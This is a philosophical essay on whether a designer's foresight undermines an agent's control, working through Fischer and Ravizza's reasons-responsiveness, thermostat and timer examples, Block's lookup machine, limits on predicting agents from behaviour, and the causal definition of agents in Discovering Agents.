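Fischer wants an account on which our standing as agents isn't easily overturned. He would still regard people as responsible if physicists announced that the laws of nature hold with a probability of 100 per cent rather than 99. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, rejects this. She holds that agency is incompatible with determinism, so a deterministic world would have no agents to hold responsible. If she is right, Ernie has no control to lose because the laws of his world are deterministic, regardless of what Diana knows.

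In *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention* (2012), Fischer gives a variation on the Black story that bears more directly on foresight, although he devised it for another purpose. Black sees that Jones is about to vote for Obama and flips a truly random coin. If it lands tails, he will make Jones vote for Romney, and if it lands heads, he will leave him alone. The coin lands heads. Nobody could have known beforehand how Jones would vote, whereas in the ordinary version Black could be sure. Yet Jones reaches his decision by the same route in both. It would be odd to say that the coin gave Jones control by making his vote unpredictable, or that Black's certainty in the ordinary version took control away.

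The foreseeing builder goes home and does nothing further, but can still be a counterfactual intervener. Vihvelin points out that such an intervener could act on a sign that comes long before the choice, even on the state of the universe before the agent's birth. Suppose the builder would have bought a different thermostat if the forecast had shown a much colder third night. Then it isn't obvious that this thermostat would have run the heater for longer on a colder night, since it might still have been in the shop. Similarly, if Ernie had been going to meet a strong reason to refuse, Diana might have assembled a different embryo, and Ernie would not have existed to respond to that reason.

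So a designer's foresight can affect what would have happened, if we count what the designer would have done differently. But for the thermostat, this only describes what the builder would have bought. Vihvelin gives a related example of how such reasoning misleads. If she jumped off a bridge, she would have arranged to wear a parachute and would survive, but nobody should conclude that she would survive a jump from the bridge as she stands there now. To learn how this thermostat responds to cold, we imagine it in a colder hut, whatever its buyer would have done about the forecast. The builder's foresight then makes no difference, because the thermostat responds to other temperatures just as it would if the builder had bought it without a forecast. Fischer and Ravizza's rule gives the same result for Ernie, since we keep his reasoning as it is, give him other reasons, and see what he does.

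### Which mechanism is it?

The rule works only if we can tell when the mechanism is the same. Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases, such as Black's electrodes. A harder case is Brown, who is addicted to a drug called Plezu and would turn down a dose only for an exceptionally strong reason. If one reaction proves a general capacity, Brown seems to have the capacity to refuse whenever he has good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result by saying that the exceptional reason would give Brown extra energy or focus, and so a different mechanism would be at work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael McKenna objects that it could just as well be the same mechanism, one that reacts only to strong reasons. McKenna's reading seems more natural. Brown's refusal for an exceptional reason doesn't show that he could refuse for an ordinary good one, just as a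 thermostat's coming on at 5 degrees doesn't show that it would come on at 17.

Ishtiyaque Haji offers a more definite rule. He holds fixed the desire that leads to the act, the motives that give the desire its strength, and the agent's scheme of values. Very few reasons would then overcome an addict's desire, given the craving behind it, so we could conclude that Brown lacks control without appealing to a second mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza could adopt this rule as a refinement of their account.

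Whether a designed agent could respond to other reasons depends largely on how we describe the mechanism behind its action. If Ernie acts from "ordinary adult deliberation", he would respond to many other reasons. If he acts from "the deliberation that Diana arranged so as to produce this act", then keeping the mechanism fixed keeps the act fixed too, and no reason could change what he does. The best ground for refusing the second description is Frankfurt's method of subtraction. If we take away Diana's plan and leave Ernie as he is, he deliberates in the same way. This works well for excluding her plan and her knowledge from the description, but less well for excluding the fact that she made him, because without some maker, or a lucky accident that produced the same embryo, Ernie would not exist.

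### Why should unrealised circumstances matter?

Fischer defends a principle, taken from Frankfurt's argument, that a fact is irrelevant to whether someone is morally responsible at all if it plays no part in the causal explanation of what he did. Black never intervened, so his presence is irrelevant. But nobody offered Matilda $1,000, and how she would have responded to such an offer also seems to play no part in explaining why she waltzed. *Responsibility and Control* thus sets Black aside but judges agents by how they would respond to offers nobody made. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers this problem, which Carolina Sartorio raised, with David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. On this view, an agent's responsiveness can help explain the act because it gives information about how the act came about.

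The answer is convincing for the hut. We told the thermostat and the timer apart by what they would have done in other weather, but they also differ in what actually happens. The cold of the room helps to trip the thermostat's switch but not the timer's. Asking what each would have done is a way of finding out about that difference. It is less clear what event in Matilda's head we can infer from the missing $1,000, though it does suggest that she is dancing because she prefers to and not in some kind of trance.

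McKenna and Paul Russell have pressed a sharper version of the worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Suppose the message about Matilda's mother actually arrives and she keeps dancing. We blame her for ignoring that reason, but in a deterministic world, given the same past, she would ignore it every time. Our evidence that she was in control is that she would have reacted to something else, such as money. Fischer and Ravizza can only repeat that one reaction shows a general capacity, and Brown has already made that doubtful. The objection seriously weakens their account, but it does not depend on a designer's foresight, and it applies to Matilda whether or not anyone knew she would keep dancing.

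Unrealised circumstances sometimes do matter. In another of Fischer's cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea and thinks he could easily save her, but can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached her. John seems not to be responsible for failing to save the child, although the sharks had no influence on his decision. Fischer answers that John is still responsible for something, and limits his principle to whether a person is responsible *at all*. We could say that John controlled whether he tried but not whether the child lived. Sharks, locked doors and standby builders can all reduce what an agent is able to bring about, but a person on the cliff who merely knew that John would walk on would not reduce it.

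### Whose mechanism?

Guidance control requires more than responsiveness to reasons, because someone could implant that responsiveness. A secret controller might stimulate a person's brain in a way that responds sensibly to whatever reasons arise. Fischer would not call the resulting reasoning the person's own, so he and Ravizza add an ownership requirement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their account, people come to own the mechanisms behind their actions by taking responsibility for them, normally while growing up. A person must see that her choices have effects and accept that others may fairly praise or resent her for those choices. She must also have reached these beliefs in an appropriate way, without trickery or brainwashing. Mele's character Beth fails this condition because brainwashers turn her overnight into a near copy of another woman, Ann. Ann meets it,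 even though the two now reason alike.

Critics have raised two objections to the condition. First, a person could escape responsibility for the harm she does by refusing to see herself as answerable for it, even though that refusal may be part of what we blame her for. Second, a thorough enough manipulator could also cause the process by which his victim takes responsibility. A defender of the condition must then either find something wrong with that process or accept that the victim acts freely.

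It is also unclear whether control requires ownership at all. Haji thinks responsiveness is enough for control, and that a manipulated agent may instead lack authenticity, because her values are not really hers. The hut example gives him some support, since a thermostat controls the temperature without ever having taken responsibility for anything. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that they are describing only the control that responsibility requires. If they are right to include ownership, a designer could deprive an agent of that control by tampering with how it comes to see itself, but not merely by foreseeing how it will. Fischer himself excludes only direct manipulation on this ground. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he accepts that the agent is responsible when the designer's work is confined to the beginning of the agent's life.

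## How does acting on what happens differ from fixing the actions in advance?

A designer who works only at the beginning of an agent's life must finish her work before the agent encounters its circumstances. The builder of the hut can specify the actions themselves, as she does for the timer, or install something whose actions will depend on what happens, such as the thermostat.

In adaptive control, a system senses and adjusts while the process it controls is running, whereas in offline control, someone fixes the actions or rules before the process runs. "Offline control" is a label for this contrast, not an established term. Engineers use "adaptive control" more narrowly, for a controller that retunes itself, so they would call the learner adaptive but not the thermostat. Both are adaptive in the sense used here.

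A hut with a thermostat involves both kinds of control. The builder exercises offline control by installing the thermostat, because she fixed its rule before the first night. The thermostat exercises adaptive control once the nights begin. If the hut has a timer instead, the only control is the builder's offline control.

Several fields draw the same contrast. Engineers call control closed-loop if the state of the process feeds back into what the controller does, and open-loop if it doesn't. A driverless car could cross an empty test track by following a stored list of turns if it always started from the same spot, but it would need sensors on a road with other traffic. Computer scientists call an algorithm offline if it has all its input before it starts and online if it must deal with each piece as it arrives. The builder with her three-night forecast is like an offline algorithm, and the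 thermostat is like an online one.

### Selecting and controlling

Abram Demski draws a related distinction in the essay *Selection vs Control*. He thinks the word "optimiser", which people apply to anything that reliably hits a small target among many possibilities, covers two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each and then output one. His example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly constructs and scores candidate solutions. A control process can't test its options first. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies along only one path, and each correction affects where it can go next. By the time anyone knows how good the path was, it is too late to try another.

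This makes a controller's success harder to measure. We can compare the option a search chose with the options it rejected. But a missile's target is small only compared with all the places the missile might have gone, and somebody has to decide which of those to count. Shepherd's measure of control has the same difficulty, since it needs a well-chosen set of circumstances.

Demski tries several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and the one he likes best is that selection is offline and control is online. An offline method can produce bad results for millions of rounds as long as the final result is good. An online method's results count from the start, which is why a developer would hesitate to train a neural network inside a website that customers are already using. Demski then gives evolution by natural selection as a counterexample, since it is obviously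 a selection process but looks much more like an online method. He doesn't explain why, but every organism that serves as a trial also lives an actual life, and the environment keeps changing while the trials go on.

A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds is another case that is hard to classify. Playing a machine doesn't change its odds, just as examining an option in a search doesn't change how good that option is. Demski still counts this as a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull.

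He uses the word "control" only for the online side. In his vocabulary "offline control" would be close to a contradiction, and the builder who writes the timer's list is selecting. She can work through a hundred lists on paper, reject those that would leave the hut cold, and keep one. This usage is reasonable and agrees with Dennett's view of the fired bullet. This report uses the word more broadly to allow for the idea that a builder can control the hut through her preparations alone, because anyone who fears a designer's foresight believes it.

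Selection and control can also be combined. A chess program searches through many moves on an internal board before it makes one on the real board, so it selects in order to control. Engineers may train a robot's controller in a simulation, where mistakes do no damage, before using it in the real world. The selection comes first, but it doesn't stop the robot from steering itself across the floor. The foreseeing builder also selects first, when she uses her forecast to pick a thermostat, and there is no more reason to think that her search stops the thermostat from controlling the temperature.

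### What a forecast can replace

If a designer knows what is coming, does it still help for her device to sense anything? A simple model gives an exact answer. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the hut is above its target temperature at step t (negative if it is below), let u(t) be the heater's correction during that step, and let w(t) be the change that the weather causes. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

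The hut starts on target, so x(0) = 0. The weather's disturbances are independent and average zero, with variance s². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its square root gives a typical error in degrees. A negative correction means the heater gives off less heat than usual.

If the heater makes no corrections, the disturbances accumulate. The variances of independent quantities add, so after T steps the error has variance T·s². With s = 1, the hut is typically about 5 degrees off after 25 steps.

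A feedback device sets u(t) = −x(t) to cancel whatever error it measures. The equation then reduces to x(t+1) = w(t), and the variance stays at s² however long the process runs. The device can't do better than that because it can't cancel a disturbance until the disturbance has changed the temperature.

A builder who knows every disturbance w(t) in advance can write a list of corrections u(t) = −w(t). Each correction arrives in the same step as the disturbance it cancels, so the error is always zero. In this model, a timer with a perfect list does better than any device that only reacts.

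Now suppose that her forecasts are slightly off, with independent errors of variance r². The list leaves each error uncancelled, and because the timer never checks the temperature, the errors add up as the weather did. After T steps the variance is T·r². The list is as good as feedback when T·r² = s², or T = s²/r². With s = 1 and r = 0.2, that happens at step 25, which is about a day if each step is an hour. The list is better before then and worse afterward.

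That result depends on whether the errors are independent and how long they last. Errors that always go in the same direction add up faster than independent ones. If the forecast is 0.1 degrees out in the same direction each hour, the hut will be a full degree off after ten hours. Real huts leak heat, though, so old errors fade. If only 90 per cent of the error carried over from each step to the next, the list's variance would never rise above about 0.21, against 1 for feedback, and the timer would remain the better device indefinitely. So whether a device needs to sense anything depends on how good the forecasts are and how long errors last.

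Even a perfect forecast produces a list that suits only the weather it predicted. If the weather is instead a fresh draw from the same climate, then at each step the heater cancels a disturbance that doesn't occur and leaves the real one uncorrected. Both contribute to the error, so its variance is 2T·s², twice what it would be with no corrections, while feedback still keeps it at s².

| Steps | No correction | Feedback | List, slightly wrong forecasts | List, perfect foresight | Perfect list, different weather |
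|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 200 |

*Variance of the temperature error, with s = 1 and r = 0.2.*

So perfect foresight makes feedback unnecessary on the actual course and nowhere else. (The timer in the original example copies the thermostat's switching instead of cancelling each disturbance, so on the actual nights it repeats the thermostat's small errors. In different weather it would do almost as badly as the perfect list.)

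"Unnecessary" means only that another device could have kept the hut warm on those nights without a thermometer. The thermostat still used its own. The feedback rule u(t) = −x(t) uses the temperature, not a forecast, so learning the weather in advance changes nothing in the feedback column.

Foresight and feedback also work well together. Suppose a device has both a thermometer and the slightly wrong forecasts, and sets u(t) to minus the current error minus the forecast disturbance. Only the latest forecasting error then remains after each step, so the variance stays at 0.04. This device does better than the thermostat at every step, and better than the list at every step after the first. Foresight increases this device's control because the device itself has the forecasts and can correct for their errors.

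### Knowing the course and knowing the policy

To write the perfect list, the builder needed to know only what the weather would be. She didn't have to consider what should happen in any other weather, and a simple count shows how much that leaves out.

Suppose a device makes one observation each night, cold or mild, and then acts. A fixed list of actions for three nights has 3 entries. A complete policy must give an action for every possible history of observations. There are 2 possible histories when the device acts on the first night, 4 on the second and 8 on the third, so the policy has 14 entries. For n nights, it has 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries. Over twenty nights, the list has 20 entries and the policy has 2,097,150.

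The device uses only 3 of the 14 entries over three nights, whatever the weather. If the heater has two settings, there are 2¹⁴ (16,384) different policies, and for any given weather, 2¹¹ (2,048) of them prescribe the same three actions. So someone who foresees exactly what the weather and the heater will do still can't tell which of 2,048 policies a sealed device has. Knowing the policy without a forecast leaves eight possible sequences of weather.

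A builder can know a policy without writing it out. "Run the heater for longer on a cold night than on a mild one" covers all 2,097,150 entries because it depends only on the latest observation. A builder who understands such a rule can work out any entry she is asked about. A rule that depended on the whole history in some irregular way would have no such summary, and she might have to know every entry to know the rule.

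Game theorists need the same distinction. Wikipedia's *Strategy (game theory)* warns against confusing a strategy with a move. A move is a single action, such as moving a bishop, whereas a strategy specifies what the player will do in every situation that could arise during the game. In their 1940s book, which established the subject, von Neumann and Morgenstern made strategies in this sense the basic objects of their theory. A player who had written out a complete strategy for chess could leave before the first move and have a delegate who had never seen the game play by following it.

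The delegate would still have to watch the board, because he couldn't tell which line of the plan applied without knowing what the opponent had played. If he had only a list of moves, he wouldn't need to look at the board to follow it, and before long he would probably try to move a piece that his opponent had already taken.

"She fixed everything in advance" can therefore mean that she fixed the actions, so that what happens later makes no difference to them, or that she fixed the policy, so that what happens later still makes a difference to which action the agent performs. The builder of the timer fixed its actions, while the builder of the thermostat fixed its policy, even if she also foresaw, to the minute, which actions the policy would produce. Perfect foresight makes the two look alike, because a designer who knows what will happen can get particular actions as well by fixing a policy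 as by listing them.

### A machine with an answer for everything

The delegate with the chess strategy only looks at the board and moves the pieces, so everything clever in his play seems to come from the absent player. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine whose cleverness likewise seems to come from its programmers. It is built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, so a team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

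The machine only has to look up its replies. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge answers, it narrows the search to conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine would have replied sensibly whatever the judge had typed, so it passes the counterfactual test. Yet the programmers wrote every reply before the conversation began. Block thinks the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. "All the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers", he writes. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on its internal processing, not only on what it does and would do.

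Block doesn't claim that the programmers have all the control as well, and his description of the machine counts against it. He compares the machine with a two-way radio, through which a person at the other end hears the questions and answers them. The machine's programmers never hear the questions, and their influence is limited to what they stored beforehand. They foresee the policy, because they wrote it, but not the course. During the test, only the machine takes in what the judge types and produces a reply that fits. By the definition at the start of this section, the machine therefore has a crude kind of adaptive control, even though it has no intelligence.

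The hut example shows that this isn't a trick of definition. Someone could replace the thermostat with a device made of a card listing the 14 entries of its policy, a thermometer, and a mechanism that follows whichever line applies. For three nights, the device would do what the thermostat would do in any weather on the list. If the thermostat controls the temperature, it is hard to see why the device doesn't, though its card has no entries for the fourth night. A similar device could replace the learner if its card covered every history of how the room had responded to the heater. Block argues that the method extends to a robot that behaves like a person in every situation, provided that its senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time. Since someone could fix the responses of practically any agent in advance for a limited period, the possibility of doing so can't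 show that an agent has no control.

Block argues that if people build a machine that can learn and solve problems by general principles, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as ours would be our own even if our parents' enormous skill had produced it. This is his reply to the objection that his argument proves too much, since one could credit any intelligent machine's intelligence to its programmers. The lookup machine is different because a programmer thought of each clever remark it makes, so the credit for a good pun belongs to a particular programmer.

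Block adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it with no programmers at all, because its processing would be just as elementary. So neither design nor foresight explains his verdict. Anyone who wants to use his machine against Ernie would have to show that Ernie merely looks up his decisions, but in Mele's story Ernie deliberates.

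### Does it matter when someone prepared the answers?

Critics first notice the size of Block's machine, which he puts at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett proposed amending that claim so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosive growth in the amount of searching. Block replied that accepting the amendment means conceding his point, since it makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the system.

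The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, uses an even larger table, with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries, but his main objections would apply to a table of any size. One compares answering live with answering in advance. McDermott first supposes that an actor sits behind the screen and types Aunt Bertha's replies. Nobody would accept this as a machine passing the test. He then replaces her with a vast troupe of actors, each of whom records a reply to one possible next question, so that a reply is ready whichever question comes. The judge is still talking to actors. The troupe then prepares two questions ahead, then three, until it has recorded replies for the whole hour before the test starts. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he treats the finished table as a recording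 of their minds and rules it out of the test, just as he would the live actor.

McDermott is right that the series has no sharp break, but the troupe becomes less responsive to the judge with each step. The live actor hears every question before she replies. An actor working two questions ahead has heard all but the last two. By the end, the actors hear nothing, and only the table's mechanism responds to what the judge says. When the actors did their thinking may not matter for who is intelligent, but it does matter for who controls the conversation as it unfolds.

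His other objection doesn't involve the actors. Suppose scientists had a program that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind and was as intelligent as she is. Programmers often speed up software by replacing a loop, which repeats the same instructions, with a long chain of separate steps that gives the same results. If the program has to run for only an hour, a mechanical series of such changes could turn it into a table like Block's. McDermott asks which change would make the intelligence disappear, and can't find a plausible answer. In his view, people who dismiss the table picture a clerk looking things up and notice that the clerk understands nothing. He thinks they should compare a person with the whole system, not with the part that looks things up.

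This depends on the assumption that a program could model a mind, a question McDermott asks his readers to leave open. Even if one grants it, a series of small changes can end somewhere very different from where it began, and Block could say that the changes gradually remove the rich processing that made the program intelligent. McDermott and Block disagree about whether the table thinks, but on either view it would respond to the judge's questions, regardless of whether actors, a compiler or an accident had filled it in.

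McDermott also mentions programs that play games better than the people who wrote them. When such a program finds a forced win, the programmer had never thought of it, because the programmer couldn't have seen so far ahead. In Block's machine, by contrast, somebody thought of every good reply first. A designer with perfect foresight of the game would foresee the winning move, but only because the program was going to find it.

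### How much can watching an agent tell us?

Block's programmers know their machine's policy because they wrote it, but most people who try to predict an agent know only how it has behaved so far. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how well they can predict a competent agent when its circumstances change.

They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect, and that it picks the decision the model predicts will turn out best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded" in the setting where people have observed it, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there. The observers see the decisions and their results, but not the model.

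Bellot and colleagues describe an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also matters. In the observed population, A helps 60 per cent of patients and B helps 40 per cent, so the system recommends A. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one particular level. The researchers construct two models that agree on everything anybody has observed but differ about these patients. In the first model, A would help 80 per cent of them and B 20 per cent, so a system with that model would go on recommending A. In the second, A would help 40 per cent and B 80 per cent, so a system with that model would switch to B. Observers could not work out which system they have, however long they watched it in the original setting.

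Only 40 per cent of the observed patients already had the blood pressure that the new drug produces. The drug changes nothing for them, so their results carry over. All of them did well on A, and half did well on B. The observers know nothing relevant about the other 60 per cent. A might therefore help as few as 40 per cent of all patients while B helps as many as 80 per cent (the 20 per cent it is known to help plus all the unknown ones), or B might help as few as 20 per cent while A helps everybody. Either treatment could look better to the system, so the observers can't rule out either decision.

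With other numbers, the observers could rule out a decision. Suppose that 90 per cent of the observed patients already had the new blood pressure. Suppose also that 80 per cent of all patients given A had this blood pressure and were helped, while 70 per cent of all those given B had it and were not helped. Then A would help at least 80 per cent under the new drug and B at most 30 per cent, so a competent system would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition for exactly when observers can rule out a decision after a known change. Roughly, the new circumstances must already have been common in the old setting. Watching the agent in several settings narrows the possibilities further. But if the observers know only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, however long they have watched.

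These results apply to competent agents whose goals the observers can see. In practice, the observers may know less. When Bellot and colleagues allow the agent's beliefs to differ slightly from the facts, the range of possible behaviour widens. If its real goal might be anything, the observers can learn nothing from watching it about how it will act in new circumstances. Knowing the agent's internal structure narrows the range, and Bellot and colleagues attribute all of the uncertainty to the observers not knowing the mechanism that produces the decisions.

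So it matters how a designer can foresee what an agent will do. The thermostat's builder understands its mechanism, and can say what it would do even at temperatures the hut will never reach. Someone who trains an agent may choose every lesson without knowing what model of the world it ends up with, and so may be no better able than an observer to say what it would do. Even if she exactly simulated every situation the agent will meet, she would learn only what it will do in those situations, not what it would do in others.

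## Is the agent the device alone, or the device together with the process that designed it?

The thermostat responds to cold, but it would respond in the same way if somebody rewired the heater to blow cold air, so on one account it isn't an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the firm acts for a reason and the rock doesn't.

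This is a demanding version of the adaptive account. Kennaway requires a controller to respond to the variable it controls, which the thermostat does. Kenton and colleagues also require the system to respond when the effects of its own actions change. They are defining agents rather than control, so a device that fails their test may still control something. But they hold that only a system that would adapt in this way can be trying to influence anything systematically.

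### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it goes left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It would also go left if the cheese probabilities stayed the same but the ice became so slippery that it slipped three times in four. If both changed, it would go right again.

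Kenton and colleagues represent this as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, and each affects the next. Each also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on what comes before it. For the choice, this is the mouse's rule; for the position, the slipperiness of the ice; and for the cheese, how often it is on each side. Arrows run from the other two mechanism variables to the mouse's rule, because changing either would change the rule, although causal models commonly assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. To find such an arrow, an experimenter changes one variable and checks whether a second one responds while holding all the others fixed.

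An arrow between mechanisms isn't enough to mark a decision. The formal definition in *Discovering Agents* picks out "terminal" links. A link from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of D is terminal if it meets two conditions:

1. D's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when the variables that W affects stop responding to W.
2. D's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism when the variables that D affects stop responding to D.

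A link from a variable's mechanism to the mouse's rule is terminal if it meets two conditions: it would remain if the variable affected nothing else, and it would disappear if the mouse's choice had no effect on the variable. The link from the cheese meets both. Nothing in the graph comes after the cheese, and the mouse would have no reason to change its rule when the cheese moved if its choice didn't affect its own position. The link from the ice fails the first condition, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its own position didn't affect whether it ate. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal link is a decision, and the variable whose mechanism the link comes from is the goal of that decision.

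The cheese comes after the mouse's choice but still affects the rule behind it, because the mouse plays many times and learns from earlier rounds. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every round and then waiting for the mouse to settle into a new rule. If someone then moved the cheese in a single round, the mouse might not get it, since it would have had no earlier rounds in which to adapt to the move.

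### Rewiring the heater

In the hut, we can treat the heater's switch as the possible decision and the room's temperature as what it affects. On a colder night, the thermostat switches the heater at different times but follows the same rule. Rewiring the heater changes the mechanism by which the switch affects the temperature. Only the learner would revise its rule in response to the rewiring, so by this test only it is an agent by itself.

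Kenton and colleagues then widen the test to include whoever made the device. If the designers had known about the rewired heater, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat "with its creation process" counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn a reward. Once the developers freeze the policy, it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, though retraining in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. So the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

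| Device | Would it switch differently on a colder night? | Would it change its rule if someone rewired the heater? | Would the builder have made it differently had she known of the rewiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | No | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learner | Yes | Yes, after a bad start | Yes, to spare it the bad start |

The last column is the same for all three devices, so the wider test reflects the builder more than the device. The timer passes as easily as the thermostat when each is tested together with its builder, and the rock would pass too if a plumber had chosen it to fit the pipe.

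When the builder learns of the rewiring also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a policy is chosen, which an agent can take into account, from changes made afterwards, which it can't. If a stranger rewires the heater on the second night, the builder is at home and can't adjust the thermostat, so it chills the hut. The thermostat and its builder can adapt together only while she is still building it, so her control is offline control.

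### Foresight without readiness to redesign

If adapting in this way gives an agent control, the builder seems to have some control. But she has it because she would have responded to a change, and she could know the outcome without being ready to respond.

A builder might have a perfect forecast and a contract to install a thousand identical thermostats. She would know to the minute when the one in a particular hut would switch. If she had learned that the hut's heater would blow cold air, she would have foreseen the hut freezing and still installed the same thermostat. Neither she nor the thermostat adapts to the change in the heater, so the two together fail the test.

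Another builder never looks at forecasts and doesn't know when the heater will run, but she tests every heater before she makes a thermostat for it. She would have noticed the rewiring and made something else, so she and her thermostat pass. She does have to be able to find out how the heater affects the room, since she couldn't have responded to a change she had no way of discovering. But she can find that out without knowing when the thermostat will turn the heater on.

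The foreseeing builder also passes the test, because she chose her thermostat for what she foresaw and would have chosen a different one if she had foreseen a cold hut. This gives her some control over the outcome without reducing the device's own control. If she had installed the learner, it would still change its rule after a rewiring, whatever she had foreseen.

### What counts as a policy?

To apply the test, someone must say which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. Ryan Carey raised this difficulty in a comment on zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*, a forum post that presents the paper. He granted that the definition works well on a diagram that already makes the division, but asked how to make it in a physical system. For example, he asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen,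 and how accurate the ant's belief about the battle would have to be. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the method relies on such a division but replied that repetition can supply one. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* illustrates this with a program that repeatedly picks a slot machine and receives a payout. The program's rule in the second round depends on which machine it picked in the first and what it won. If we leave the first pick and payout out of the graph, the way the machines pay is linked directly to the program's later rule. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph like the mouse's. In effect, repetition separates ordinary variables, which can vary from round to round, from mechanisms,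 which persist across rounds.

This works for the learner, which deals with the same heater hour after hour, but it helps less with a designer who makes one thing once. We can still ask what the designer would have done if somebody had told her about the rewiring, and Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because we can tell them what has changed. But this is a thought experiment about one person, and we can no longer separate her policy from her circumstances by watching many rounds.

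Everitt argued that a spinal reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". Evolution has no foresight, so if natural selection can stand in the same relation to a reflex as the builder does to her thermostat, a maker can contribute agency without foresight. One may well think it a stretch to call natural selection a decision-maker, since nearly every part of every living thing would then belong to some larger agent. Someone who rejects the comparison for that reason needs to say what the builder adds that natural selection doesn't, and the example of the builder with the thousand identical thermostats shows that foresight alone is not enough.

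Everitt also suggested that some things are "proper agents", meaning that they are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from whatever made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, whereas an ant probably doesn't quite qualify. He called his thoughts on this half-developed, but the distinction helps with Ernie's case. Ernie would presumably reconsider his act if he learned that it would have an entirely different effect. Diana might have made a different embryo if she had known the same thing thirty years earlier, so she can qualify as a proper agent too, but that is no reason to deny that Ernie is one.

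### Moving the boundary

The answer can also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Another appendix to *Discovering Agents* gives an example with three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. When the graph includes all three, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision, because people would have produced a different one if they had measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is to produce a certain thermometer.

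The first two results don't conflict. In the smaller graph, "the mechanism of the thermometer" covers everything that led to this thermometer, including the designer's choices. Labelling the thermometer a decision means that a decision led to it, not that the thermometer made one. Likewise, if we leave the hut's builder out of the graph but let our experiments change what she would have built, the thermostat will look like an agent because of her.

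The procedure also has trouble distinguishing agents that share a goal. When a robot helps a person get what she wants, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent, a result that Kenton and colleagues call incorrect and hope to fix. If we drew one graph with the builder's setting of the dial and the learner's switching, both directed at a warm hut, the procedure would probably merge the two as well. This would not prove that the builder and the learner are one agent, because the procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, not by who makes them.

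In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency always depends on choices like these. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a prior decision, and together these decisions make up a "reference frame". We can count a person holding a stick as one system or two. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of setting it to 20. The hut's thermostat, which follows a fixed rule linking inputs to actions, is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in the rule does.

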